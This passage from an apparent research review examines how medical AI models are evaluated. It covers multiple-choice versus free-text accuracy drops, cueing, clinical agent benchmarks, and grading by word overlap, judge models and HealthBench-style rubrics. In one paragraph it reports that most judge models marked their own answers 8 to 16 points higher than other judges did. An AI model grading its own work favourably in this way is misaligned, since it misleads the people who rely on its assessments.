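Existing tests also give little evidence of how well models handle some of these requests. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) classified 18,707 consumer questions from six public test sets. Only 5.5% of the questions were about managing a chronic disease, while chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States. Only 5.2% of the questions included laboratory results.

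### Questions about medical images

Researchers have built both fixed-label and free-text systems for medical visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about an X-ray, scan or microscope slide. Two common test sets are VQA-RAD, which has 3,515 questions about 315 radiology images, and PathVQA, which has 32,799 questions about pathology images. Roughly half the questions in each are closed, mostly yes/no, and the rest are open.

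Most early systems were networks trained as classifiers, with each answer in the data as a class. This worked for yes/no questions but not for long, varied answers. A few systems wrote the answer word by word instead, but *Q2ATransformer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that these often produced answers that did not exist.

Q2ATransformer was a compromise. It still chose from a list, but it also learned a representation of each answer on the list, in these steps:

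1. One network turns the image into numerical features, and another does the same for the question.
2. A third network joins the two sets of features and calculates how each one relates to the others, for example how a word in the question relates to a region of the image.
3. The model has a learned vector, a row of numbers, for each candidate answer. It compares these vectors with one another and then with the joined features, so that each vector takes in the parts of the image and question that matter for that answer.
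4. A final layer turns each vector into a score $z_i$ and then a probability, $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-z_i})$. The system returns the answer with the highest probability.

Unlike the softmax, this formula calculates each answer's probability independently, so the probabilities do not have to sum to one. If every candidate scores −3, each gets a probability of about 0.05. The system would still return one of them unless a developer set a minimum probability.

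Liu and colleagues compared Q2ATransformer with earlier systems and with a version that had no answer vectors:

| System | PathVQA, yes/no | PathVQA, open | VQA-RAD, open |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMQ, an earlier classifier | 84.0% | 13.4% | 53.7% |
| MMBERT, an earlier generator | not reported | not reported | 63.1% |
| Q2ATransformer without answer vectors | 86.73% | 47.53% | 69.13% |
| Q2ATransformer | 88.85% | 54.85% | 79.19% |

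The version without answer vectors was an ordinary classifier, but it answered 47.53% of the open PathVQA questions correctly, more than three times MMQ's score. Much of the early systems' trouble with open questions therefore came from how they processed images and questions, not from choosing answers from a list. Adding answer vectors raised the score by another 7 points on PathVQA and 10 on VQA-RAD.

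Q2ATransformer still could not give an answer that was missing from its list, and a longer list would slow it down. It compares every answer vector with every other, so going from 1,000 answers to 70,000 would mean 4,900 times as many comparisons.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Medical Vision-and-Language Applications and Their Techniques*, found that most of the systems they reviewed were still classifiers. Some systems used a classifier for closed questions and a generator for open ones. They also criticized the test questions, such as whether an image contains the left lung, because doctors and patients rarely ask them.

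Systems from 2025 and 2026 use both approaches. The system in *Alignment, Mining and Fusion* (2025) writes its answers instead of choosing from a fixed list. *CMI-MTL* (2025) and *KG-CMI* (2026) combine classification with training in writing answers to open questions, and the KG-CMI team credits the free-text training with helping its model learn more robust features. *MedProb* (Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios, 2026) predicts the answer to a multiple-choice question from a model's internal representations, without generating text. This method outperformed prompting.

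Open questions about images remain difficult. On one test set in *Aloe-Vision* (2026), the 72-billion-parameter model scored 77.58 on multiple-choice questions and 49.63 on open ones. *Option-Aware Retrieval and Task-Specific VLM Adaptation for Medical VQA* (Kirscher, Koser and Pirk, 2026) describes a competition entry that got 93.20% of multiple-choice questions right, compared with 29.43% for the organizers' unadapted baseline. On open questions, the entry scored below that baseline on both measures.

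Training on fixed answers does not always have this effect. In *OpenMedReason* (2026), training mainly on questions with closed answers raised a model's average score on open questions from 34.18 to 54.74. That score measures how many words a reply shares with the reference answer, so part of the gain could come from learning the expected wording.

### A diagnosis is only part of the work

A model can name the right disease and still do much of the clinical work badly. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 333 tasks written by clinicians. In each, the model talks to a patient played by another language model, uses tools to order tests or look up records, and records a diagnosis. It has 32 turns, and tool use counts toward them. The typical task requires it to ask about four topics and use five tools.

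A model completes a task only if it meets every requirement. Let $D$, $W$ and $A$ be 1 if the diagnosis is right, all the required tools have a completed call and the details of those actions meet the task's rules, and 0 otherwise. With $H$ as the share of required topics that the model asks about, the score is

$$s = D \times W \times A \times \mathbf{1}[H = 1],$$

where the last term is 1 only if the model covers every topic.

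Claude Opus 5 did best, giving the right diagnosis in 90.7% of tasks but completing only 29.4%. On average, the 31 models gave the right diagnosis in 73.6% of tasks and completed 13.4%. GPT-5.3-codex diagnosed 84.4% of cases correctly but completed only 3.6%. Scoring only the diagnosis would have missed most of these failures.

The all-or-nothing scoring makes the models look worse than counting individual steps would. A model that used each of five required tools 85% of the time, independently, would use all five in only 44% of tasks ($0.85^5 \approx 0.44$), about the same as Claude Opus 5's 44.1%. Some omissions may matter little to a patient, but a missed test can be serious. Removing the limit on steps did not reliably fix the problem. On a subset of 50 tasks, Claude Opus 5 completed 34% with the usual limit and 38% without it.

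These results support only part of the case for free text. They show that a diagnosis label leaves out much of a consultation, but the models that failed were free to write anything. These models also did fairly well at the most open-ended part, since Claude Opus 5 asked about 89.9% of the required topics on average. It had more trouble using the tools, which it chose from a list of 3 to 24, although it had to fill in details such as the name of a test or the dose of a drug itself.

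### When the task really is a choice

Supporters of fixed lists reply that many clinical steps are choices, whatever form the conversation around them takes. An emergency department has a set number of urgency levels, and a billing system accepts only valid codes. Free text has no advantage here, because someone would have to convert it into a level or a code. Xiao and colleagues also point out that a code or a dose is easier to check than an open answer.

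The reply is convincing for triage, where four actions can cover every patient if one of them is to ask for more information. It is less convincing for using diagnostic codes to answer patients. Rajkomar and colleagues decided against classifying consumers' questions with ICD codes because the codes presuppose a confirmed diagnosis, which people asking about symptoms usually do not have. The codes work in a hospital because a doctor has already done the open-ended work of questioning the patient, examining them and interpreting the tests before the hospital assigns one.

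Longer lists also make it harder for people to agree on the right entry. Ely and colleagues asked 11 people to classify the same 100 questions and measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.70 with five broad categories, 0.62 with 26 and 0.53 with all 64. A developer who lengthens a list to cover more patients may therefore get an answer key that experts dispute more often.

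## Whether scores with answer options carry over to questions without them

Most published accuracy figures for medical models come from multiple-choice exams, although most patients' questions don't include answer options. Since 2025, several teams have measured how much this matters by giving the same models the same questions with and without the options. When the options were removed, the change in accuracy ranged from a drop of about 40 percentage points to a small gain.

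### The size of the drop

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested twelve models on 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets. In the first run, they gave each model four options and had it pick a letter. In the second, they gave it only the question and had it write an answer, and a judge model checked whether that answer matched the text of the correct option. They left out PubMedQA because hiding its three fixed answers would not make the questions open-ended.

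Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with answer options to 50.9% without them. Every model did worse, with drops ranging from 23.9 points (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 40.0 points (MedGemma 4B). The average drop was largest on MedMCQA, at 36 points, compared with 29 on MedQA and 28 on MedBullets.

Two other studies also found large drops in scores. One of them, *It is Too Many Options* (Singh, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025), paired multiple-choice questions with free-response versions to make a test called FreeMedQA. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B scored an average of 39.43 points lower on the free-response versions.

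*ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,035 diagnostic cases from five datasets. The models received each case in pieces over several turns, with the question at the end. Average accuracy was 76.9% with answer options and 57.0% without. The gap was widest on a set of public dermatology cases, where accuracy fell from 79.7% to 44.3%. Even GPT-5-mini, which scored 100% with options on a second set of skin cases, scored 84.8% without them.

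### How much of it is guessing

Some of the drop is luck. A model that has no idea of the answer still gets a four-option question right a quarter of the time, but a blind guess in free text is almost never right. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses evenly among the four options on the rest. Its expected accuracy $p$ is

$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{4p-1}{3}.$$

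For the average of 82.3% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, $k$ is about 76%. Guessing therefore explains about 6 of the 31 points, which leaves about 25 unexplained.

The correction is larger for weaker models, because they have more questions to guess on:

| Model | With options | Corrected for guessing | Without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 86.4% | 65.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.9% | 85.2% | 60.0% |
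| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 81.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 77.7% | 46.5% |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 71.7% | 38.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4% | 69.9% | 49.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 50.4% | 30.1% |
| Mean of all twelve | 82.3% | 76.4% | 50.9% |

Before the correction, Llama 3.1 8B seems to depend on the options much more than GPT-5.6 Luna does. Afterwards, both lose about 20 points.

The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or has nothing to go on, but a model can often do better than chance on a question that it could not answer in free text. To see how much better it would have to do, take the free-text score as the share of answers that the models really know. To reach 82.3% with options, they would have to choose correctly on

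$$\frac{82.3-50.9}{100-50.9} \approx 64\%$$

of the remaining questions. Ruling out two options and guessing between the other two would give only 50%. The same calculation for ROUNDS gives 46%.

A model could beat chance by recognizing an answer it would not have produced unaided, such as the name of a rare disease, or by eliminating some of the wrong options. Doctors do both, and both take medical knowledge. But a model could also pick up on cues in how the examiners wrote the options, which would not help with a real patient.

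### Cues in the options

One way to look for cues in the answer options is to show the model the options without the question. In the FreeMedQA study, GPT-4o got 37.34% right this way, and the three models averaged 6.70 points above chance.

Newer models do better at choosing answers without seeing the questions. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5-mini chose correctly on 44.1% of MedQA questions and 41.4% of MedMCQA questions when shown only the answer options. They told the model that it had been trained on the test and should recall the answer or else guess, so some correct answers could come from memory, but others clearly involved inference. In one case, the options were a foot brace, two operations on the forefoot, and reassurance. GPT-5-mini inferred that the hidden question was probably about distinguishing clubfoot from a milder deformity in babies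 that usually corrects itself, and correctly chose reassurance.

Nananukul and Kejriwal tried a harder version of this test to find out whether models had memorized these public test questions. The model had to rebuild the hidden question from its options, which should be easier if it has seen the question before. They used a judge model to check whether the new question matched the original. The success rate ranged from 9.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 26.8% for Qwen 3.7 Plus.

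Models answered 88.4% of multiple-choice questions correctly when they could rebuild the question and 81.0% when they could not. Without options, the scores were 62.9% and 48.4%. But memorized questions cannot account for most of the multiple-choice score, because the questions that models could not rebuild made up at least 73% of the set for every model, and accuracy on them was still 81.0%.

It is also doubtful that the models rebuilt the questions from memory. In a check of 120 successful reconstructions, two runs of another language model rated 107 as inferable from the options and textbook knowledge. Neither run found one that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. This check is fairly weak, because the models had been instructed not to invent patient details. In a stronger check, models saw the first half of a question and had to complete it word for word. Naming the source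 dataset made almost no difference to how closely they matched the real text. The reconstruction test therefore seems to measure mainly how much the options reveal about the question.

*Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence about cues from an exam on a fictional organ, the Glianorex. A physician invented the organ and wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this account into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote four-option questions from it, 488 in all. The researchers gave the questions, in English and French, to models that had never seen the textbooks.

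The models averaged 63.8%. Two physicians scored 27% on a sample of 100 questions, about what blind guessing would give. Applying the guessing formula to the models' average would imply that they knew 52% of the answers, although they could not have known any of these facts. The formula therefore removes only part of the help that options give.

Griot and colleagues examined how another model, DeepSeek-V3, reached its 70.1%. With the questions hidden, it got 46.5% right. In its written reasoning, it sometimes applied facts about real autoimmune diseases to the invented ones. It also used test-taking strategies, such as preferring a very specific answer when the others were generic. It showed no significant tendency to choose longer or shorter answers.

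The 63.8% is very close to the 64% that models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study would need on the questions they could not answer freely. The match is partly a coincidence, but the 63.8% shows that cues can be strong enough to produce a gap of that size. Cues in real exams may be weaker, because language models wrote the Glianorex questions and other language models may easily identify the answer each question was built around. Options-only scores on real exams, at around 40% for MedQA, are somewhat lower than DeepSeek-V3's 46.5%, though they come from different models.

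These cues depend on options written for a particular question. A fixed label set gives no such cues about the patient, since a triage tool offers the same four actions whether the patient has appendicitis or a cold. Exam scores with supplied options might therefore overstate how well a model would do even in a product with fixed labels, although none of these studies tested that.

### People also do better with options

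In the FreeMedQA study, people lost 22.29 points on the free-response versions, more than half as much as the models. Some of the models' drop is therefore probably due to things that make free response harder for anyone, such as not being able to guess from a list. The models lost about 17 points more than people, which suggests that they benefit more from the options. This split is rough because the size of a drop also depends on the starting score.

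Medical educators have studied this effect for decades and call it cueing. Schuwirth, van der Vleuten and Donkers (1996), in *A closer look at cueing effects in multiple-choice questions*, described two forms. Options can lead candidates to a right answer they would not have written themselves, or away from one they would have. Scores on an exam with options can therefore understate some candidates' ability, and the same could be true of some models.

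### Questions that do not work without options

A model can also lose points because a question no longer makes sense without its options. One of the MedMCQA questions that Nananukul and Kejriwal used asks for "the true statement" about a particular baby tooth. Any true statement about that tooth would then be a fair answer, but only one matches the key. They don't describe any step for removing questions like this.

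ReMedQA used GPT-4.1 to reword the last sentence of each question so that the question could stand alone without answer options, and dropped any question for which this was impossible. This removed only 14 of MedQA's 1,273 questions but about 28% of MedMCQA's.

These figures give a rough upper limit on how much such questions could have affected Nananukul and Kejriwal's results. Suppose 28% of their MedMCQA questions also needed their options, and that models got 76.3% of these right with options and none without. They would then account for about 21 of the 36 points lost on MedMCQA, and about 8 of the 31 lost overall. On MedQA, such questions could account for only about one point of the loss.

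ROUNDS largely avoids the problem because it uses only cases that ask for a diagnosis, which a model can give without a list. Its average drop on MedMCQA was 14 points, the smallest of its five datasets, whereas MedMCQA had the largest drop in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study. The two studies tested different sets of models, but both included GPT-OSS 20B, which lost 23 points on the MedMCQA diagnosis questions in ROUNDS and 34 on Nananukul and Kejriwal's general sample. The larger drop on the general sample would be expected if many of its non-diagnosis questions depended on their options.

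Filtering does not catch every unsuitable question. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, used text patterns to select questions that should work without options. Medical experts who graded answers to a sample of these questions marked the question itself as invalid in 167 of 1,200 annotations. The paper's headline drops of 28.4 and 31 points come from questions with reworked options, for example with the right answer replaced by "none of the answers is correct", so they do not measure the effect of removing the options.

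Even a question that works without options can have several good answers. In the abdominal case, a doctor asked for the next step might reasonably suggest blood tests, an ultrasound scan or a call to a surgeon. If only one of these is among the four options, the options reveal which answer the examiner has in mind. In free text, a grader who looks for a match with the key will mark the other two wrong.

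A senior physician on the Polish project found examples of this among 74 answers on which experts and a judge model disagreed. Some answers fitted a valid reading of the open question that the original options would have ruled out. Others were right but less specific than the official answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal's judge compared each answer with the key, so their 50.9% probably excludes some answers a doctor would accept.

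### When the drop almost disappears

ReMedQA tested eleven models on MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU, and found very different results. Without options, the five large models lost only 2.5 to 4.8 points. GPT-5-mini, for example, fell from 90.6% to 85.8%. All six small models gained 5.0 to 11.9 points. Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that the wrong options distract small models, which would be the harmful kind of cueing.

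Three of the studies tested GPT-OSS 20B on MedQA questions. Its scores with options were almost identical, but its scores without them were up to 26 points apart:

| Study | With options | Without options | How the judge model graded free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocchieri and colleagues | 85.8% | 83.9% | Matched it to an option; a second model could accept other valid answers |
| Nananukul and Kejriwal | 85.3% | 62.0% | Compared it with the correct option |
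| Fang and colleagues | 85.8% | 58.3% | Matched it to an option; answers with no match were wrong |

ReMedQA removed only 14 questions from MedQA, too few to explain this. Grading probably explains part of it, because matching an answer to the nearest option can make a vague answer count as correct. If a model wrote "an inflamed organ in the lower right abdomen", a judge that could see the four options in the abdominal case would probably use them to choose appendicitis, even though the model had not named it.

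But ROUNDS also matched answers to options, and it still found a large drop. ReMedQA's second judge could have added at most about 10 points, because no more than 10% of answers on any dataset failed to match an option. ROUNDS also doesn't seem to have graded too strictly, since two physicians who checked a sample confirmed only about 69% of the matches its judge had accepted.

The studies also differed in how they asked the questions. ReMedQA reworded them to stand alone and ran GPT-OSS 20B at medium reasoning effort. ROUNDS used low effort, spread each case over several turns and asked only for diagnoses. Any of these choices could affect the scores, and no study has varied them one at a time. GPT-5-mini's scores without options also differed between the studies, at 90.1% in ReMedQA and 75.0% in ROUNDS, although it scored 94.4% on MedQA with options in both.

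Grading one set of free-text answers by all three methods would take little effort and would show how much of the difference comes from the graders. Until someone does this, the size of the drop is very uncertain. For a good current model on MedQA, it could plausibly range from a few points to more than 20.

### Medical training

Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medically trained models rely more on options than general models do, because the two MedGemma models had the largest drops in their study. The other studies do not support this. In ROUNDS, the MedGemma models had the smallest drops of the seven models, about 12 and 15 points when weighting each dataset by its number of cases. GPT-OSS 20B, a general model, dropped about 28 points. In ReMedQA, two of the three medically trained models gained slightly more from removing the options than the general models they were built on, and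 the third, MedGemma 4B, gained less.

The two MedGemma models and Qwen 3.5 9B had the three largest drops. They also seem to have done much less reasoning in the free-text run, so some of their loss may have nothing to do with the options. Nananukul and Kejriwal published the number of tokens each model used, counting both the prompt and the reply. These three models used only about a tenth as many tokens per question without options as with them, while the other nine used between 23% and 75% as many. The token counts with options include PubMedQA, but its long abstracts would have added to every model's total.

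### Ranking and level

Even if answer options inflate scores, the scores could still show which models are better. Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *EHRNote-ChatQA*. Each item in their test is a series of questions about a patient's hospital discharge summaries, such as which symptoms led to an admission. They compared 23 models on 200 of these series, first with five options per question and then in free text. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.948 for questions about the content of the notes and 0.934 for questions about where in the notes the answer came from.

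A correlation of this kind measures how close the scores are to a straight line. It would be 1 even if every model scored exactly 30 points lower without options, so it provides no evidence that the two formats give similar scores. The rank correlation, which measures the order of the models more directly, was a little lower, at 0.879 for content and 0.890 for sources. The models' accuracy on content also ranged from 43% to 98% on the full test with options, and almost any reasonable test would rank models with such different scores roughly correctly.

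Removing the options also seems less likely to lower scores on this test than on a medical exam, because a model has to find the answers in the notes instead of recalling them. The questions make sense without options too, because the team wrote each question before its answers.

The other studies show a similar pattern, however. Their published scores give these rank correlations:

| Study | Models | Mean with options | Mean without options | Rank correlation |
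|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nananukul and Kejriwal | 12 | 82.3% | 50.9% | 0.91 |
| Cocchieri and colleagues | 11 | 73.6% | 76.1% | 0.85 |
| Fang and colleagues | 7 | 76.9% | 57.0% | 0.82 |

The models rank in roughly the same order whether their average score falls by 31 points or rises by about 3. Multiple-choice scores are therefore a reasonable way to separate strong models from weak ones, but they are poor predictors of how often a model will correctly answer a patient's typed question.

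Removing the answer options changes the gaps between models' scores more than it changes their ranking. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, the larger model from each company outscored the smaller one by an average of 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without, so the scores with options understated the larger models' lead. In ReMedQA, however, the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 35 points with options to 18 without.

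Multiple-choice scores also depend on details other than the options, such as the instructions. Lasik and colleagues gave models the same Polish exams with two sets of instructions. The older set included a sample answer, which some models tended to copy. The new set left it out and, where possible, restricted the reply to valid answers. Meditron3-70B's average rose from 16.8% to 55.8% with the new set, a change almost as big as the largest drop in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study. Scores for most of the strongest models barely changed.

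Two models can also swap places when the options are removed, even if the rank correlation is 0.9. On MedQA, Nananukul and Kejriwal found that MedGemma 27B beat GPT-OSS 20B by 92.0% to 85.3% with options but lost by 62.0% to 56.1% without them. In ROUNDS, the reversal went the other way, with GPT-OSS 20B winning by 85.8% to 75.3% with options and MedGemma 27B winning by 64.2% to 58.3% without them. A hospital choosing between them for a chatbot could not rely on either exam score and would have to compare them on free-text questions with the instructions and reasoning settings it planned to use.

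## Whether free-text answers can be graded reliably

A program can grade a choice from a list exactly, but a free-text answer is harder to grade. In the abdominal case, a reply could correctly name appendicitis, give a painkiller dose ten times too high and never mention pregnancy. The grader has to decide how much each part matters and whether anything is missing.

### Types of partly correct answer

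Answers can be partly right in several ways. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) sorts answers into eight types by how they relate to a reference answer. The types were designed for general short-answer questions but also fit medicine. Suppose the abdominal patient asks what is wrong and what to do tonight, and the reference answer is "Appendicitis; go to the emergency department".

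| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact | "Appendicitis; go to the emergency department." |
| Equivalent | "Your appendix is probably inflamed. You need emergency care now." |
| Alternative correct | A different right answer, where the question allows several |
| Overinclusive, valid | The right answer, plus the fact that surgeons often remove the appendix |
| Partial | "Appendicitis." |
| Overinclusive, invalid | The right answer, plus advice to take a laxative in the meantime |
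| Invalid | "Probably a kidney stone." |
| Contradictory | "This is not appendicitis. Stay at home." |

The table lists the types from most to least correct, with the first three about equal. This order is debatable in medicine, because a correct diagnosis accompanied by a fatal dose recommendation can do more harm than a wrong diagnosis that a doctor soon corrects.

### Counting shared words

The oldest automatic methods count the words that an answer shares with a reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and researchers often combine its precision and recall into an F1 score. BLEU counts sequences of up to four words and penalizes answers that are too short.

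ROUGE-1 grades an answer by the words it shares with a reference answer, so it can score a dangerous answer higher than a safe one. If the reference is "Do not give ibuprofen", the dangerous answer "Do give ibuprofen" shares three words with it, so its precision is 3/3, its recall 3/4 and its ROUGE-1 score 0.86. The safe answer "Avoid drugs like ibuprofen" shares only one word and scores 0.25.

BERTScore compares numerical representations of words, so it can give credit for a paraphrase. McKinney and colleagues warn that such methods can still be insensitive to negations, numbers and names.

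*MediQAl* (Bazoge, 2026) shows how misleading these scores can be. The dataset includes 4,969 open questions from French medical exams, with reference answers averaging 35 words. Bazoge scored models' answers using word overlap, BERTScore and a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which compared each answer with the reference. As a baseline, Bazoge also scored the opening words of each question as if they were the answer.

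| Answers from | ROUGE-1 | BLEU-4 | BERTScore | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.34 | 1.89 | 76.91 | 82.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.65 | 2.04 | 76.69 | 74.29 |
| GPT-4o | 15.18 | 1.71 | 75.89 | 68.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.33 | 1.62 | 74.89 | 52.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 13.26 | 1.58 | 66.54 | 65.70 |
| Opening words of the question | 7.93 | 0.65 | 72.56 | 10.06 |

DeepSeek-R1 scores higher than o3 on ROUGE and BLEU but almost 8 points lower under the judge. The judge could be wrong, but o3 also did better on the dataset's single-answer multiple-choice questions (73.15% to 67.03%), which a program can score exactly. The repeated questions even get a higher BERTScore than the answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B.

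Word overlap is more useful when the reference is very short. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, the answer keys averaged 3.4 words. With rarer words given more weight, answers that the judge model accepted contained an average of 71% of the key's wording, compared with 21% for rejected answers.

Yotkova and colleagues tested how well scoring methods ranked answers of different types. Given two answers, BLEU gave the more correct one the higher score 51.6% of the time, ROUGE-L 55.4% and BERTScore 56.2%, when chance would give 50%. Their own method, CAP, reached 77.7%. It turns the reference and the answer into full statements, $g$ and $a$, and uses a language model to estimate whether each follows from the other:

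$$\text{CAP} = 0.85\,D(g \to a) + 0.15\,D(a \to g)$$

Here $D$ is the probability that the second statement follows from the first, plus 0.3 times the probability that the first leaves it open. In an ideal case, a partial answer follows from the reference but leaves the rest of the reference open, so it scores $0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.3 \approx 0.90$. An answer with extra content that the reference neither supports nor contradicts scores $0.85 \times 0.3 + 0.15 \approx 0.41$, whether the addition is true or false. In the tests, CAP scored a valid addition above an invalid one only 69% of the time. Any method that relies only on a reference answer has this difficulty, because it cannot check details that the reference omits, such as a dose.

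### Experts and judge models

McKinney and colleagues call human review the gold standard, but note that it is hard to scale and that reviewers may disagree. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) measured how much physicians disagreed and how well judge models could replace them. Five models each answered 3,800 fill-in-the-gap questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Physicians marked the answers correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to decide.

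All ten physicians marked the same 200 questions. On average, two physicians agreed on 84.1% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.61, although they could see a reference answer. They agreed much less about how difficult the questions were.

Nine models then marked the same answers. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' majority verdict 87.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.694. When Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, average agreement was 88.3%, with a kappa of 0.709. Gemini 3 Flash was therefore about as reliable as a physician on this task. The weakest model, Gemma 3 4B, had a kappa of 0.327. A majority vote of five models was no better than Gemini 3 Flash alone.

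High average agreement can hide favouritism. Four of the five models that marked their own answers gave them higher marks than judges from other model families did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. The fifth gave its own answers lower marks. Most judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family. Physicians scored Gemini 2.5 Flash at 66.0% and GPT-5 Nano at 56.6%, a 9.4-point gap that a bias at the upper end of this range could reverse. The usual precaution is to choose a judge from a different family, as Bazoge did.

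Judge models also rarely abstained from grading an answer. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini gave a definite verdict on all 19,000 answers, while the median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Research teams therefore can't rely on these judges to identify doubtful cases for a physician to review.

Nananukul and Kejriwal had an expert check 50 verdicts from their judge, Claude Sonnet 5. The expert agreed with 49 and rated the other as borderline, because the model's answer was DNA damage in general while the answer key was breaks in both strands. With only 50 verdicts, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 90% to nearly 100%. The expert was a veterinarian, not a physician, and saw the judge's verdict and reasoning before giving an opinion, which may have encouraged agreement.

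The check also tested a fairly easy task, so its near-perfect agreement is weak evidence that a judge can grade open advice reliably. The judge had to decide whether an answer meant the same as a key of three or four words, which already contained the correct medical answer. In the abdominal case, that could mean deciding whether "inflamed appendix" matches "appendicitis". A judge of open advice would also have to decide whether the patient needs to be seen tonight, whether the painkiller is safe and what questions the reply should have included.

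### How HealthBench works

A rubric makes open advice easier to grade by splitting the grading into small questions. OpenAI recruited 262 physicians from 60 countries to write the rubrics for HealthBench, according to the news site TechRound. They wrote 48,562 criteria for the benchmark's 5,000 conversations. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty.

The scoring works as follows:

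1. The model being tested writes the next reply in a conversation.
2. A judge model, GPT-4.1 in the original version, decides whether the reply meets each criterion.
3. A program adds the points for all the criteria met, including any penalties, and divides the total by the most points a reply could earn.
4. The final score is the average over all conversations, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

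If $p_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not, the score for one conversation is

$$s = \frac{\sum_j m_j\,p_j}{\sum_j \max(p_j, 0)}.$$

Here is an invented rubric for the abdominal case:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Advises going to an emergency department now | +10 |
| Names appendicitis as a possibility | +7 |
| Raises the chance of pregnancy | +5 |
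| Advises against eating before a doctor has seen the patient | +3 |
| Recommends a laxative | −8 |

A reply can earn at most 25 points. Suppose a model writes a fluent, sympathetic reply that names appendicitis and tells the patient to go to hospital, but leaves out pregnancy and food. It scores $17/25 = 0.68$, because the two omissions lose 8 points and the writing style earns none. If the reply also recommends a laxative, its score falls to $9/25 = 0.36$. A reply that only recommended a laxative would score $-8/25 = -0.32$.

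Points earned on other criteria can also offset a dangerous omission. A reply that meets every positive criterion except the advice to go to hospital would get $15/25 = 0.60, not far below the first reply's 0.68, although leaving out that advice could be fatal. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test with 30 criteria per case, gives no credit to replies that meet too few of them. This penalizes thin answers, but a reply could still pass without meeting the most important criterion.

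### Current scores

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's o3 scored 0.61 on a sample of HealthBench conversations. In April 2026, OpenAI released a harder successor, HealthBench Professional, which tests replies to clinicians. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that it has 525 cases and adjusts scores for length. Without this adjustment, a model could gain points just by including more material in its answers.

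According to the benchmark's abstract, reproduced on the website Wizwand, at least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric. OpenAI chose cases that were difficult for its own recent models, and in about a third of them, physicians were deliberately trying to make the model fail. Other physicians also answered every case for comparison. They worked within their own specialties and had web access and unlimited time.

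GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0 and the physicians scored 43.7, according to the news aggregator TokenFeed. The model's lead is impressive because the choice of difficult cases should have put it at a disadvantage. But replies earn more rubric points when they cover more of the expected points, and a specialist writing to a colleague may leave out what the colleague already knows. In *MedRealMM* (2026), another rubric-based test, which uses Chinese online consultations that include images, physicians who had time to deliberate scored higher than the best model on a subset of cases.

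### How well rubric graders agree

Physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 physician judgments on 29,511 pairs of a reply and a criterion. The physicians were split on 22.5% of the pairs.

Pairs of physicians disagreed about 22% of the time. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people who marked at random at that rate would disagree $2 \times 0.77 \times 0.23 \approx 35\%$ of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore roughly $1 - 0.22/0.35 \approx 0.4$, well below the 0.61 for short German answers.

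Few disagreements came from unusually strict or lenient physicians. Removing the votes of the seven biggest outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians mostly agreed on replies that were clearly good or bad and split on those in between. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Test writers could therefore reduce some disagreement by giving more information about the patient, but missing context and ambiguous questions explain only a small part of it.

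OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians (macro-F1 of 0.709) about as well as they agreed with one another. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports similar results for the open model Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for physicians judged against their colleagues. These models are as good as another physician at applying a criterion, but physicians' agreement with one another is fairly low.

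Disagreements over single criteria add up to differences in a reply's overall score. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of rubric items (kappa 0.51), and their overall scores for the same reply differed by an average of 0.235. That is almost as much as a reply in the abdominal example would lose by leaving out both pregnancy and food. Averaging over thousands of conversations cancels much of this random variation, so a benchmark can compare two models fairly precisely even though its score for any single reply is unreliable.

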